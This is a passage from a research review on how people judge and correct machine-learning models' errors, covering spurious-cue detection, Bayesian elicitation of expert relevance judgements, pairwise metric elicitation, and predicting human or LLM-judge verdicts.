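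The second experiment used a real model and 25 people with some training or experience in machine learning. The model started with about 6,460 words and phrases and learned from 400 reviews. For each of 56 words, participants saw how the model scored on another 100 reviews with and without it. Whenever they deleted a word, the system retrained the model. Participants deleted 28 words on average, and the scores favoured deletion for only about half of those.

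Participants watched the model improve on the 100 reviews that provided the feedback, where the average F1 score (which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases) rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that participants had not seen, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was not statistically significant, so the deletions probably made no difference there on average.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to local decisions. Each participant looked at one word and one current version of the model, but the value of a word depends on all the other words the model can use. The feedback was also noisy. An accuracy of 77% on 100 reviews has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the average difference participants saw between keeping and deleting a word was 4 to 5 points, so many of the apparent gains could have been due to chance. Even when a participant ended up with a better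 model, its score had gone up and down along the way.

To see whether the result was specific to one task, Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 runs with three datasets, three learning algorithms and several rules for accepting a change. One rule used only the emotional strength of the words, one used only the scores, and one combined them as the practitioners had. None produced a reliable net benefit. Results improved slightly on film reviews but worsened slightly on tweets and spam emails.

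Wu and colleagues showed that people did not improve ordinary accuracy by deleting words, but they did not test whether the deletions would help where a cue stops working. The unseen reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so any misleading cue in the training data would have kept working on them. Deleting it would have looked useless or harmful even if the deletion was right, just as removing earrings slightly lowered the average accuracy of Khani and Liang's lipstick classifier.

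People who judge explanations can also be misled by a cue, such as length. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied a tournament in which people forecast world events and explained their reasoning in writing. Other forecasters rated the usefulness of these explanations from 1 to 5, following a checklist of good practice and without seeing the forecast probabilities. Across 5,190 explanations, the average rating correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count but at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

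Chance plays a large part in whether an event happens, so no measure could have predicted the accuracy of single forecasts very well. But the explanations contained more information than the raters used. A language model checked the same explanations for sixty reasoning patterns, and a score based on those patterns had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy.

Forecasters who wrote more on average also tended to be more accurate, with a mean correlation of 0.30 across seasons. A long explanation is therefore weak evidence of a good forecaster, but it doesn't make a particular forecast right. A rater who rewards length makes much the same mistake as a classifier that relies on the water. The raters were judging usefulness, though, and a longer text may be more useful to a reader even if the forecast is no better. In a separate forecasting dataset, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single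 forecasts about as well as the language model's scores did.

### When the machine chooses the examples

A person's opinion of a model also depends on which examples they see. In active learning, the model chooses the examples for a person to label, usually those it is least certain about, because those labels should improve it most. Explanatory active learning also shows the person the model's prediction and an explanation for each example, and the person can correct both. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) points out that if the model is confidently wrong about some kind of example, it is unlikely to choose those examples. The person then sees a selection that makes the model look better than it is, which the paper calls narrative bias.

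One example has 941 blue points and 100 red points on a plane, with the red points in 25 small clusters. After about ten training examples, the classifier has found a few of the red clusters and labels everything else blue with high confidence. It then requests labels for points near the edges of the clusters it has found. Before long, it predicts these points well and gives good explanations for its predictions, so the person concludes that it has learned the task.

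If the classifier had found five clusters of four points each, it would still mislabel 80 of the 100 red points. Its overall accuracy wouldn't show this, because labelling all the blue points and 20 red ones correctly gives 92%.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose letting the person choose the examples, guided by a summary of the whole model. Their prototype divides the data into ten groups and shows a typical member of each with the model's label. In simulations, this method uncovered the missing red clusters much faster than active learning did. It still worked well when the simulated user was only moderately good at picking the worst group. In one such setting, a group with ten more errors than another was 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

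No real people took part, however, and the simulation made the user's job easy. Even after choosing a poor group, the simulated user went straight to a point the model had got wrong. Real users would have to find that point themselves, and the experiments on spotting errors suggest they would often fail.

### What separates the good results from the bad

People are better able to spot a wrong cue when they know which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps could reveal a planted tag if someone ran them on pictures containing the tag and for the class associated with it. TCAV could also reveal the tag if someone supplied it as a concept to test. These explanations are therefore more useful for checking a suspected cue than for finding an unsuspected one. The cue also has to be visually distinct. Both methods worked for tags and stripes but worked less well for a blurred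 background, even when the researchers tested for it. The experiment with captions showed that knowing the candidate cues is not enough if the explanation doesn't distinguish between them.

Human judgement also adds more when data are scarce. Raghavan and colleagues measured what a classifier would gain from an ideal judge who picked out its most informative words. Across 20 newsgroup topics, the average F1 score rose from 0.07 to 0.22 with seven labelled documents, and from 0.21 to 0.29 with 22. With 1,000 documents, the classifier did better using every word. Wu and colleagues saw the same trend in simulations, where deleting features helped slightly with 500 examples, had no clear effect with 1,000 and hurt slightly with 5,000.

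The number of exceptions to a misleading cue may matter more than the total number of examples. A person who knows that habitat doesn't define a bird could therefore still add useful information to a dataset as large as Waterbirds, where exceptions are rare. This is an inference, since neither of these studies varied the number of exceptions.

People notice more when they consider the case before the model. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants price all twelve apartments before learning about the model. After that, seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting the inflated prices. In the fourth experiment, participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms moved further from the inflated predictions, and again seeing the formula made no significant difference. Someone, or another model, must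 recognise the unusual cases before such a message can be shown.

Experience with machine learning seems to matter less. The practitioners in Wu and colleagues' study weighed a word's emotional strength against the model's score in almost the same way as the crowdworkers, although they differed less from one another. Even with real feedback, they did not improve the model. Wu and colleagues suggest that a system should treat such decisions as noisy evidence instead of commands, and return to an earlier version of the model when the decisions conflict.

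## How can an opinion be elicited and calibrated as a number?

If we treat a person's opinion of a model as noisy evidence rather than a command, probability theory gives a rule for how much it should change the model. Applying the rule requires knowing how often someone who gives this kind of answer is right, but people rarely supply that number. Researchers have had to assume it, estimate it, or find questions that don't require it.

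### An answer as evidence

The simplest approach is to treat the expert's number as exact. Soare, Ammad-ud-din and Kaski (2016), in *Regression with n→1 by Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, predicted a patient's response to a treatment by multiplying each genetic feature by a weight and adding up the results. When the expert stated a weight, it replaced the one learned from other patients. The experts were simulated, and real experts seldom know such weights.

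*Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2016) also lets the expert say only whether a feature is relevant, and allows for the expert being wrong. Its model is a sparse linear regression, a weighted sum of features in which most weights are zero.

Each feature j has a weight wⱼ and a relevance indicator γⱼ. If γⱼ = 0, the weight is exactly zero. If γⱼ = 1, the weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the data determine its sign and size. Every feature has the same prior probability ρ of being relevant. Daee and colleagues set ρ to 0.3 when predicting star ratings from the words in product and restaurant reviews.

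The expert's answer enters as one more observation. Let π be the probability that the expert is right. The expert then says "relevant" with probability π if γⱼ = 1 and with probability 1 − π if γⱼ = 0. By Bayes' rule, the answer "relevant" multiplies the odds of relevance by π/(1 − π), and "irrelevant" divides them by the same factor. Starting from a probability of 0.3, one answer has these effects:

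| π | Factor | Probability after "relevant" | Probability after "irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

A feature's average weight is its probability of relevance times its weight if relevant. If a word's weight if relevant is estimated from the data as 0.4, raising its probability of relevance from 0.3 to 0.5 raises its average weight from 0.12 to 0.20. The expert does not have to say how much the word should count, which people find hard to do.

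With hundreds of features, the order of the questions matters. For each feature, Daee and colleagues calculated how much either answer would change the model's predictions, weighted the two changes by how likely each answer was, and asked about the feature with the largest expected change. In one test, the model started with 100 restaurant reviews and a simulated expert whose answers came from the reviews left out of training and testing. The squared error fell from 1.20 to 1.18 after 25 answers in this order, compared with 185 answers in random order or 94 extra reviews picked at random. Ten real people then judged all 824 words from a set of kitchen product reviews, and the chosen order beat the random order for each person.

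In *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) applied the method to very scarce data, with samples from only 51 patients with a blood cancer to cover 3,032 genetic features and 12 drugs. Two specialists, a senior researcher and a doctoral candidate, said whether a feature was relevant to a drug and, if they could, whether it raised or lowered the response. Always predicting the average gave an error of 1.06, and the model without the specialists' answers had an error of 0.93. The senior researcher's answers lowered the model's error to 0.86 and the doctoral candidate's to 0.92, but two people are too few to show that seniority made the difference.

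In both studies, the researchers chose π or a prior for it without testing the experts. Daee and colleagues used 0.95 and 0.9 for simulated experts and 0.7 for real people. Sundin and colleagues gave π a prior equivalent to having seen the expert get nine of ten answers right, and updated it using the data. If the data then clearly contradicted five of the next ten answers, the estimate would fall to 14 out of 20, or 0.7, and each later answer would multiply the odds by 2.3 instead of 9.

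This approach has a serious weakness when the fault is a misleading cue. "Relevant" here means that a feature helps to predict the labels in data like the training set, as the water does on Waterbirds. Suppose the data put the odds that the water belongs in the model at a million to one. If an expert with a π of 0.95 calls it irrelevant, the odds fall only to about 53,000 to one. A model that also estimates π will treat the objection as the expert's mistake. And since neither answer would change the predictions much, the procedure for choosing questions is unlikely to select one about the water. To keep the data from overriding the expert's answer, the indicator would have to represent something the training data provide little evidence about, such as whether the feature will still predict the label elsewhere.

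### Counting the same data twice

Under Bayes' rule, the model can multiply in the expert's answer as a separate factor only if the answer is independent of the training data, given the truth about the feature. Sundin and colleagues told their specialists to answer from general knowledge, but note that the specialists had already seen the patient data. The problem is more obvious when people see the model's estimate before giving their own.

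Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, designed a correction for this. They asked people to use a slider from 0 to 1 to judge how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant to a kitchen product's star rating. The sliders started at 0 for one group and at the probability the model had calculated from 500 training reviews for the other, and participants knew this.

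The correction assumes that participants combine the number shown with their own knowledge by Bayes' rule. Let A stand for the strength of that knowledge, scaled so that 0.5 means no information, values near 1 favour relevance and values near 0 count against it. A rational participant's answer then satisfies

odds of the answer = odds shown × A/(1 − A)

and dividing by the odds shown recovers what the participant added:

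A/(1 − A) = odds of the answer / odds shown

For "best", the model's estimate was 0.89 (odds of 8.1) and the average answer was 0.90 (odds of 9). The ratio of the odds is 1.11, so A is about 0.53 and the participants seem to have added almost nothing. For "good", the estimate was 0.26 (odds of 0.35) and the average answer was 0.71 (odds of 2.4). The ratio is 7.0, so A is about 0.87. The table compares the final probabilities with those from a system that uses the slider value directly as A. These figures use average answers, whereas the study corrected each person's answers separately.

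| Word | Shown | Answer | A after correction | Final probability, corrected | Final probability, slider value used as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| good | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Without the correction, the model's estimate counts twice, once in the model and once in the participant's answer. This makes the probability of "best" too high. It also leaves "good" at 0.46, although participants had already taken the model's low estimate into account and still answered 0.71. With the correction, the final probability for each word, taken alone, is the participant's answer.

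Daee and colleagues recruited 48 students and researchers and analysed 45 of them, leaving out three who had skipped most of the questions or finished implausibly fast. They measured squared error on 4,649 new reviews:

| Group | No answers used | Answers used directly | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders started at 0 (23 people) | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Sliders started at the model's estimate (22 people) | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

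The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people. It accounts for about 30% of the total improvement in that group.

### Do people combine evidence as the correction assumes?

The better predictions don't prove that the correction recovers what people know. In the group that saw no estimates, answers still correlated at 0.33 with the model's estimates, presumably because people's answers and the data reflected some of the same facts. In the group that saw the estimates, the correlation was 0.46, and the correction reduced it to −0.017. A correction that removed only the model's influence should have left a correlation closer to 0.33.

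However, when people agree with the model's estimate, the correction can wrongly imply that they had no opinion of their own. People who saw no estimate gave "best" an average of 0.80, which is a fairly firm view. Someone with that view who saw the model's estimate of 0.89 and followed Bayes' rule should have answered 0.97. The average answer was 0.90, perhaps because people who agree with a number tend to leave it alone. The error is more extreme for "great", where the model's estimate rounded to 1.00 and people who saw it answered 0.95. This gives an A below 0.1, as if they thought the word irrelevant, but people who saw no estimate gave it 0.83.

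Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, would have a similar effect. Suppose someone's own knowledge about "good" justified an A of 0.87, but they moved the slider only half as far as they should have in log odds. They would answer 0.48 instead of 0.71, and the correction would give an A of only 0.73. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that sliders are prone to anchoring and that people are not fully rational.

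Ten of the 22 people said they had not paid much attention to the estimates, yet the correction helped them too. They may have been influenced without noticing. Or a slider value of 0.9 may be weaker evidence than odds of nine to one, in which case the correction would help by stopping the model from giving it the full weight of those odds. Applying the same correction to the other group, who had not seen the estimates, would help to separate these explanations, but the study reports no such test.

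In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) report a later, larger experiment on how people revise their beliefs after advice from an AI system. They showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Participants answered on a slider with no starting value, to limit anchoring. An AI assistant then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers.

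Under Bayes' rule, advice of fixed reliability multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A factor of 3 moves a belief of 0.50 to 0.75 but a belief of 0.02 only to 0.06. Across 60,252 pairs of beliefs, people did the opposite. They changed their beliefs most when the advice contradicted an extreme belief and hardly moved when it confirmed one. Two models in which people move towards a belief that fits the advice predicted their answers better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule did. These participants gave their own view first, the reverse of the order in the slider study, but the results still cast doubt on dividing by the odds shown.

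Even a person who uses Bayes' rule can count evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses someone who treats an AI system's information as independent of their own when the two overlap. Dividing by the odds shown can't remove this overlap. If a cook has already read many of the training reviews, the division removes the odds the cook was shown but not what the cook learned from the reviews.

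### Asking for comparisons

In metric elicitation, a person repeatedly chooses between two classifiers instead of giving numbers, and an algorithm works out what weight on each type of error would explain the choices. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with the example of a doctor who uses a model to detect cancer.

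Suppose the doctor values each healthy patient correctly cleared at a and each cancer correctly detected at 1 − a. A missed cancer is then as bad as (1 − a)/a false alarms. If the model gives a patient a probability p of having cancer, flagging the patient has an expected value of (1 − a)p, and clearing the patient has an expected value of a(1 − p). Flagging is better when p is greater than a. The doctor's ideal threshold for flagging patients is therefore a, so finding that threshold shows how bad the doctor considers a missed cancer relative to a false alarm.

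Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, give a version of the algorithm that searches over thresholds:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Divide it into four equal parts, which gives five thresholds including the ends.
3. For each pair of neighbouring thresholds, show the doctor how many errors of each kind they produce, and ask which result is better.
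4. Keep the lower half of the interval if the best threshold is one of the two lowest, the upper half if it is one of the two highest, and the middle half if it is the middle one.
5. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough, then take its midpoint.

Halving the interval is safe because the doctor's satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls as the threshold increases.

As an example, take a model whose probabilities are accurate and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Among 1,000 patients, a threshold t then misses 500t² cancers and raises 500(1 − t)² false alarms. Suppose the doctor's choices treat a missed cancer as four times as bad as a false alarm, so that a is 0.2, although the doctor could not have stated this ratio. In the first round, a threshold of 0.25 misses 31 cancers and raises 281 false alarms, which is equivalent to 406 false alarms in total. The totals for thresholds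 of 0 and 0.5 are 500 and 625, and higher thresholds do worse still. The search continues as follows:

| Round | Interval | Best threshold | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.156 to 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.188 to 0.219 |

The midpoint is 0.203, which implies that a missed cancer is as bad as 3.9 false alarms. Training can use this ratio as the weight for each cancer case. The search takes 20 comparisons, or at most 15 with a shortcut described in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022).

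The later choices are very close. In the fifth round, the doctor has to decide whether 18 missed cancers and 330 false alarms are better or worse than 21 missed cancers and 318 false alarms. By the doctor's own standard, the two differ by less than half a false alarm. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers when two classifiers are nearly equal in value. They prove that the resulting error in the costs grows at most with the square root of the smallest difference the person can reliably detect, so even small lapses in judgement can cause large errors. If the doctor in the example can't distinguish totals that differ by 25 false alarms per 1,000 patients, any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 may seem best. A threshold of 0.1 would imply that a missed cancer is as bad as 9 false alarms, while 0.3 would imply that it is only as bad as 2.3.

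Ali and colleagues ran the first test with real people, asking ten volunteers to compare cancer classifiers. The volunteers' choices implied that a missed cancer was as bad as anywhere from about 2 to 31 false alarms. Everyone knew which error was worse, but nobody was fully confident about how much worse. On 15 further comparisons, each person's ratio predicted between 73% and 100% of their choices. The study had no baseline, however, and some of those choices may have been so easy that a wide range of ratios would have predicted them. Because the ratios varied so much between people, someone also has to decide whose ratio the model should use.

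More recent versions cover other trade-offs but have no results with human users yet. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds considerations such as money. With two classes and two such considerations, its algorithm recovered a simulated user's weights almost exactly, but needed 120 comparisons. The paper also describes an earlier extension by Hiranandani that penalises differences in accuracy between groups. Such an extension could help decide how much average accuracy to give up for better worst-group accuracy on a dataset like Waterbirds.

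Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, doubt that non-experts can compare tables of error rates, so they use real cases instead. Their method measures how much a person values a cautious answer such as "shirt or coat". Suppose that in four cases a cautious classifier always names two labels, one of them right, while a second classifier names a single label and is right three times. Someone who prefers the cautious classifier must value a correct pair at more than three quarters of a correct single answer. Each preference roughly halves the range of values still possible. On six datasets, the method never needed more than 12 cases in a round, but the user was again simulated.

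Comparisons of this kind measure how bad an error is but don't identify its cause. They can set the size of a correction once someone has identified the misleading cue.

### Scoring the expert

Statisticians and psychologists have studied how to turn expert opinion into probabilities since the 1960s, according to the review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021). In SHELF, an established procedure summarised in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025), experts receive training in probability, give individual estimates, discuss them and agree on a joint view. A statistician then fits a distribution to that view. The procedure is slow and expensive, so it suits a few important quantities better than hundreds of features.

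Studies repeatedly find that experts are overconfident. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) warns that experts will overestimate their own accuracy, which would distort any direct estimate of how often an AI system will be right when the expert is wrong. Asking experts for their own π has the same problem.

Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, tests experts with questions whose answers the researchers already know. It gives more weight to experts whose probabilities are accurate and whose ranges are not needlessly wide. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes how researchers used the method in 2019 to combine 22 specialists' estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level.

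The same approach could replace the assumed π in relevance feedback with a measured value. Researchers could ask people about features already known to be relevant or irrelevant and count the mistakes. This would also show whether a "yes" is as strong a piece of evidence as a "no", as a single π implies. If someone calls 65% of the relevant words relevant but also 10% of the irrelevant ones, a "relevant" multiplies the odds that a word is relevant by 6.5, while an "irrelevant" divides them by only 2.6. For misleading cues, the test questions would have to come from data in which some cues are known to fail.

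Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models in place of experts. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently help. They then used 30% of the questions to recalibrate the intervals for the rest. They divided each error by the width of the stated interval and found the value that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed. If that value is 1.5, every new interval extends 1.5 times its original width on either side of the estimate, making it three times as wide. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The method relies on new questions resembling the old ones, and it corrects the width of the intervals without making the estimates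 more accurate.

A language model can also turn an expert's sentence into a prior. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) describes a prediction task to a model in 100 different wordings, each time asking for a mean and a standard deviation for every weight in a linear model. It averages the resulting Gaussians to form the prior. Experts can add what they know to the task description in plain language. In a study using home sensors to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia, this prior needed only about 15 labelled examples to reach an accuracy that an uninformative prior reached more than six months later. The paper does not compare it with priors from human experts.

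In *Scalable Delphi*, a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, gave risk estimates that differed from a human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, less than the difference between two human panels. This shows only that the simulated panel agrees with human opinion. If the human experts were overconfident, a panel that imitates them well would be too.

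## Can a person's judgements of a model's errors be predicted?

People can judge hundreds of words or pictures, but a training set may contain millions. ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures in each of its 1,000 classes. People took 14 seconds to judge a document in Raghavan and colleagues' study, and at that rate one person would need about 5,000 hours to look at every ImageNet picture once. Researchers have therefore collected a small number of judgements, trained a second model to predict them, and used its predictions for the remaining examples. The second model learns people's mistakes along with their knowledge, and it can add its own mistakes.

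### From a few hundred words to the whole list

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, used this approach to find misleading words in film reviews, Kindle book reviews, online comments and tweets. Their method has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier that gives each word a coefficient, for example to separate positive film reviews from negative ones.
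2. List the words with the largest coefficients. For film reviews there were 366, including "enjoyable" and "Spielberg".
3. Estimate how much each word affects the label by comparing similar sentences with and without it.
4. Ask people to label some of the words as genuine or spurious.
5. Train a second classifier to predict those labels from the results of step 3.
6. Remove words from the first classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious.

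The comparison in step 3 takes up to five words on either side of the word and searches the other sentences for the most similar context. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one. With labels of 1 and −1, the difference is 2. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matches "under the direction of Kevin", and both reviews are positive, so the difference is 0. A word's estimated effect is the average difference over all the sentences containing it. Some sentences have no close match, so the second classifier also receives several measures of match quality.

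Two people labelled each word, and they agreed on about 96% of them. If they had labelled the film words at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 55%. The table gives the number of labelled words and the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the second classifier scores a randomly chosen spurious word higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, and guessing would give 0.5.

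| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on a related dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

Labels from film reviews therefore helped with Kindle reviews and vice versa, so people might not have to label words again for each new dataset. With so few words, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so most of the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance.

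A predicted label is much weaker evidence than a second person's opinion. If the scores of spurious and genuine words follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.776 corresponds to labelling about 70% of words correctly. By the rule for expert answers, a prediction this accurate multiplies the odds by about 2.4, whereas the opinion of someone who agrees with the annotators 96% of the time multiplies them by 24. Wang and Culotta suggest using the predicted probabilities to set priors on word coefficients, which suits weak evidence better than removing words does. They tested only removal.

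The second classifier also seems to have learned a misleading cue of its own. On film reviews, it gave more weight to the average similarity of the matches (a coefficient of 1.3) than to the estimated effect of the word (0.8). Words with close matches tended to be genuine, but a rare genuine word may have no close match. Wang and Culotta found that many of the errors came from such words. In the comments, the classifier ranked "parasites" among the five words most likely to be spurious, although the annotators had called it genuine.

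Removing words had different effects on two groups of sentences. In the minority group, a spurious word points to the wrong label, as in a negative review that mentions Spielberg, while in the majority group it points to the right one. Removing words in the predicted order raised the AUC on the minority group by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. It lowered the AUC on the majority group by about 20 points for both kinds of review, and because that group was larger, overall performance gradually fell.

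The gain on the minority group doesn't prove that the annotators were right, because removing any strongly positive word, even "wonderful", helps on negative sentences that contain it and hurts on positive ones. On film reviews, the predicted order did much better than a random order, so the second classifier found words that the annotators objected to. Testing whether those words would stop working elsewhere would require reviews from another source.

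Researchers can also simulate the person. *HuaSLIM* (Ren and Xiong, 2023) used E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements, to estimate how long a reader would look at each word. Ren and Xiong calculated how strongly each word is linked to a label, once using the language model's attention and once using the simulated reader's, and rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1. A word that scores 0.8 for the model and 0.2 for the reader gets a shortcut score of (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. The language model is then trained with less confident targets on sentences that contain high-scoring words.

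This method needs no human labels, but readers can look at a word without judging it to be good evidence. They often skip short, common words, so the method could flag a necessary cue such as "not".

### Spreading one verdict over many pictures

Pictures have no words to label, so Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, used a network's internal features instead. They chose a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because the features in the last hidden layer of such networks often correspond to things people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied the average activation of each of the layer's 2,048 features by its weight for the class and kept the five features with the largest products.

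Five crowdworkers judged each feature. They saw the five pictures that activated it most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and altered versions that exaggerated whatever the feature responded to. They then said whether the feature responded to part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if most of them chose a separate object or the background. Across 232 classes, 160 of the 1,160 features counted as spurious.

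Singla and Feizi applied each verdict to the 65 pictures in the class that activated the feature most, so 5,800 answers produced 75,400 highlighted regions. To check that a feature responded to the same thing in all 65 pictures, they showed workers the five with the highest activations and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said the highlights in both sets showed the same thing.

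Researchers can then use the regions to test other models. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Adding noise to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points, but adding the same noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points.

However, the workers judged only whether something was part of the object, which doesn't settle whether a model should use it. All five features for "space bar" counted as spurious, and one responded to the other keys on the keyboard. Space bars rarely appear without other keys, so someone might reasonably want the model to keep using those keys as a cue. The method also misses cues that have no location in the picture, such as a person's gender. The 95% figure doesn't measure whether the original verdicts were right.

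Researchers have also tried to predict whether a person will accept a saliency map. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 participants nine versions of each map, which differed only in display settings such as the highlighting threshold. Participants selected every version they thought captured the object faithfully. One group saw plain masks, another contour lines and a third heatmaps.

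People were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than too little. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered at least three quarters of the object but at most a quarter of the highlight fell on it. They accepted 2.4 when the map had the opposite fault. For maps that covered too much, the average also varied by type of display. It was 4.2 for contours, 3.9 for heatmaps and 2.6 for masks.

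Zhao and colleagues then fitted a model that predicts acceptance from the display settings, the type of misalignment, how spread out the highlight is, and its overlap with the object (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). Each increase of 0.1 in overlap multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.5 for masks and 1.8 for contours. The model is meant to help designers choose a display, and a prototype shows them the predicted response to each setting.

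It would miss an important kind of error if used as a source of corrections. A highlight that covers both the bird and the lake should make someone suspect that the classifier relies on the background, but people tend to accept such highlights. A stricter threshold can also shrink the visible highlight until it fits the bird, which can lead people to accept it even though the classifier hasn't changed.

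### What people expect a model to get wrong

The methods above predict what people will object to when they see it. People also form expectations about where a model will fail, and these affect what they use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these expectations the human generalisation function. Participants in their study saw only how a model had answered one other question. A related proposal is to predict what people would forecast after reading a hypothesis in plain language instead.

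Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions, drawn from 79 tasks, make about 267 million ordered pairs, too many to ask about. Most randomly chosen pairs did not change anyone's estimate, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs that probably would. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

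BERT achieved an AUC of 0.81 when predicting whether people would change their estimate on 492 test pairs. A baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was correct scored 0.60. GPT-4 scored 0.64, but it was given only ten examples, while BERT was trained on more than 18,000. The test also favoured BERT because most of the pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of an earlier version's predictions, a selection that leaves out pairs with less certain predictions.

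BERT's predictions suggest that people learn more from failures than from successes. The average predicted chance of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues used the predicted beliefs to test which language models behave as people expect. If people rely on a model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 matched their expectations best of the eight models, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they require a 99% chance, GPT-4 did worst, scoring 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. This second difference is small and depends on predicted beliefs, but some of the failures are easy to recognise. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about saving and spending, which made people more confident that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong.

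People's expectations are therefore a poor guide to which answers are wrong, but they can show where to look, because nobody would have thought to correct a failure they didn't expect.

### Language models in place of people

A language model could also give the verdict itself. To be a good substitute, it would have to agree with people about how serious an error is as well as whether there is one. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, tested this with Chinese picture captions that each contained one mistake. Twenty-five students and several language models rated the captions from 0 to 100. These are the estimated averages when the picture was visible, where a lower rating means a more serious error:

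| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 | 35 |

People considered a wrong colour much worse than a wrong age, while GPT-4o rated the two about the same. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, came closer to the human order but separated the errors less clearly. If GPT-4o's ratings set the training weights, colour errors would count for too little. The human order also differed in an earlier study with a slightly different set-up, where people rated colour errors as worse than gender errors. The main experiment used only eight pictures, so the results may not hold for other captions.

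Using several language models would help if they made different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.39. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. For nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. So when the nine agree, they could be wrong up to 15% of the time.

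In about half of the mistakes on those 51 items, the wrong answer was "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items had that label. Models that rely on negation make this kind of mistake, so the judges may share the fault they are supposed to detect.

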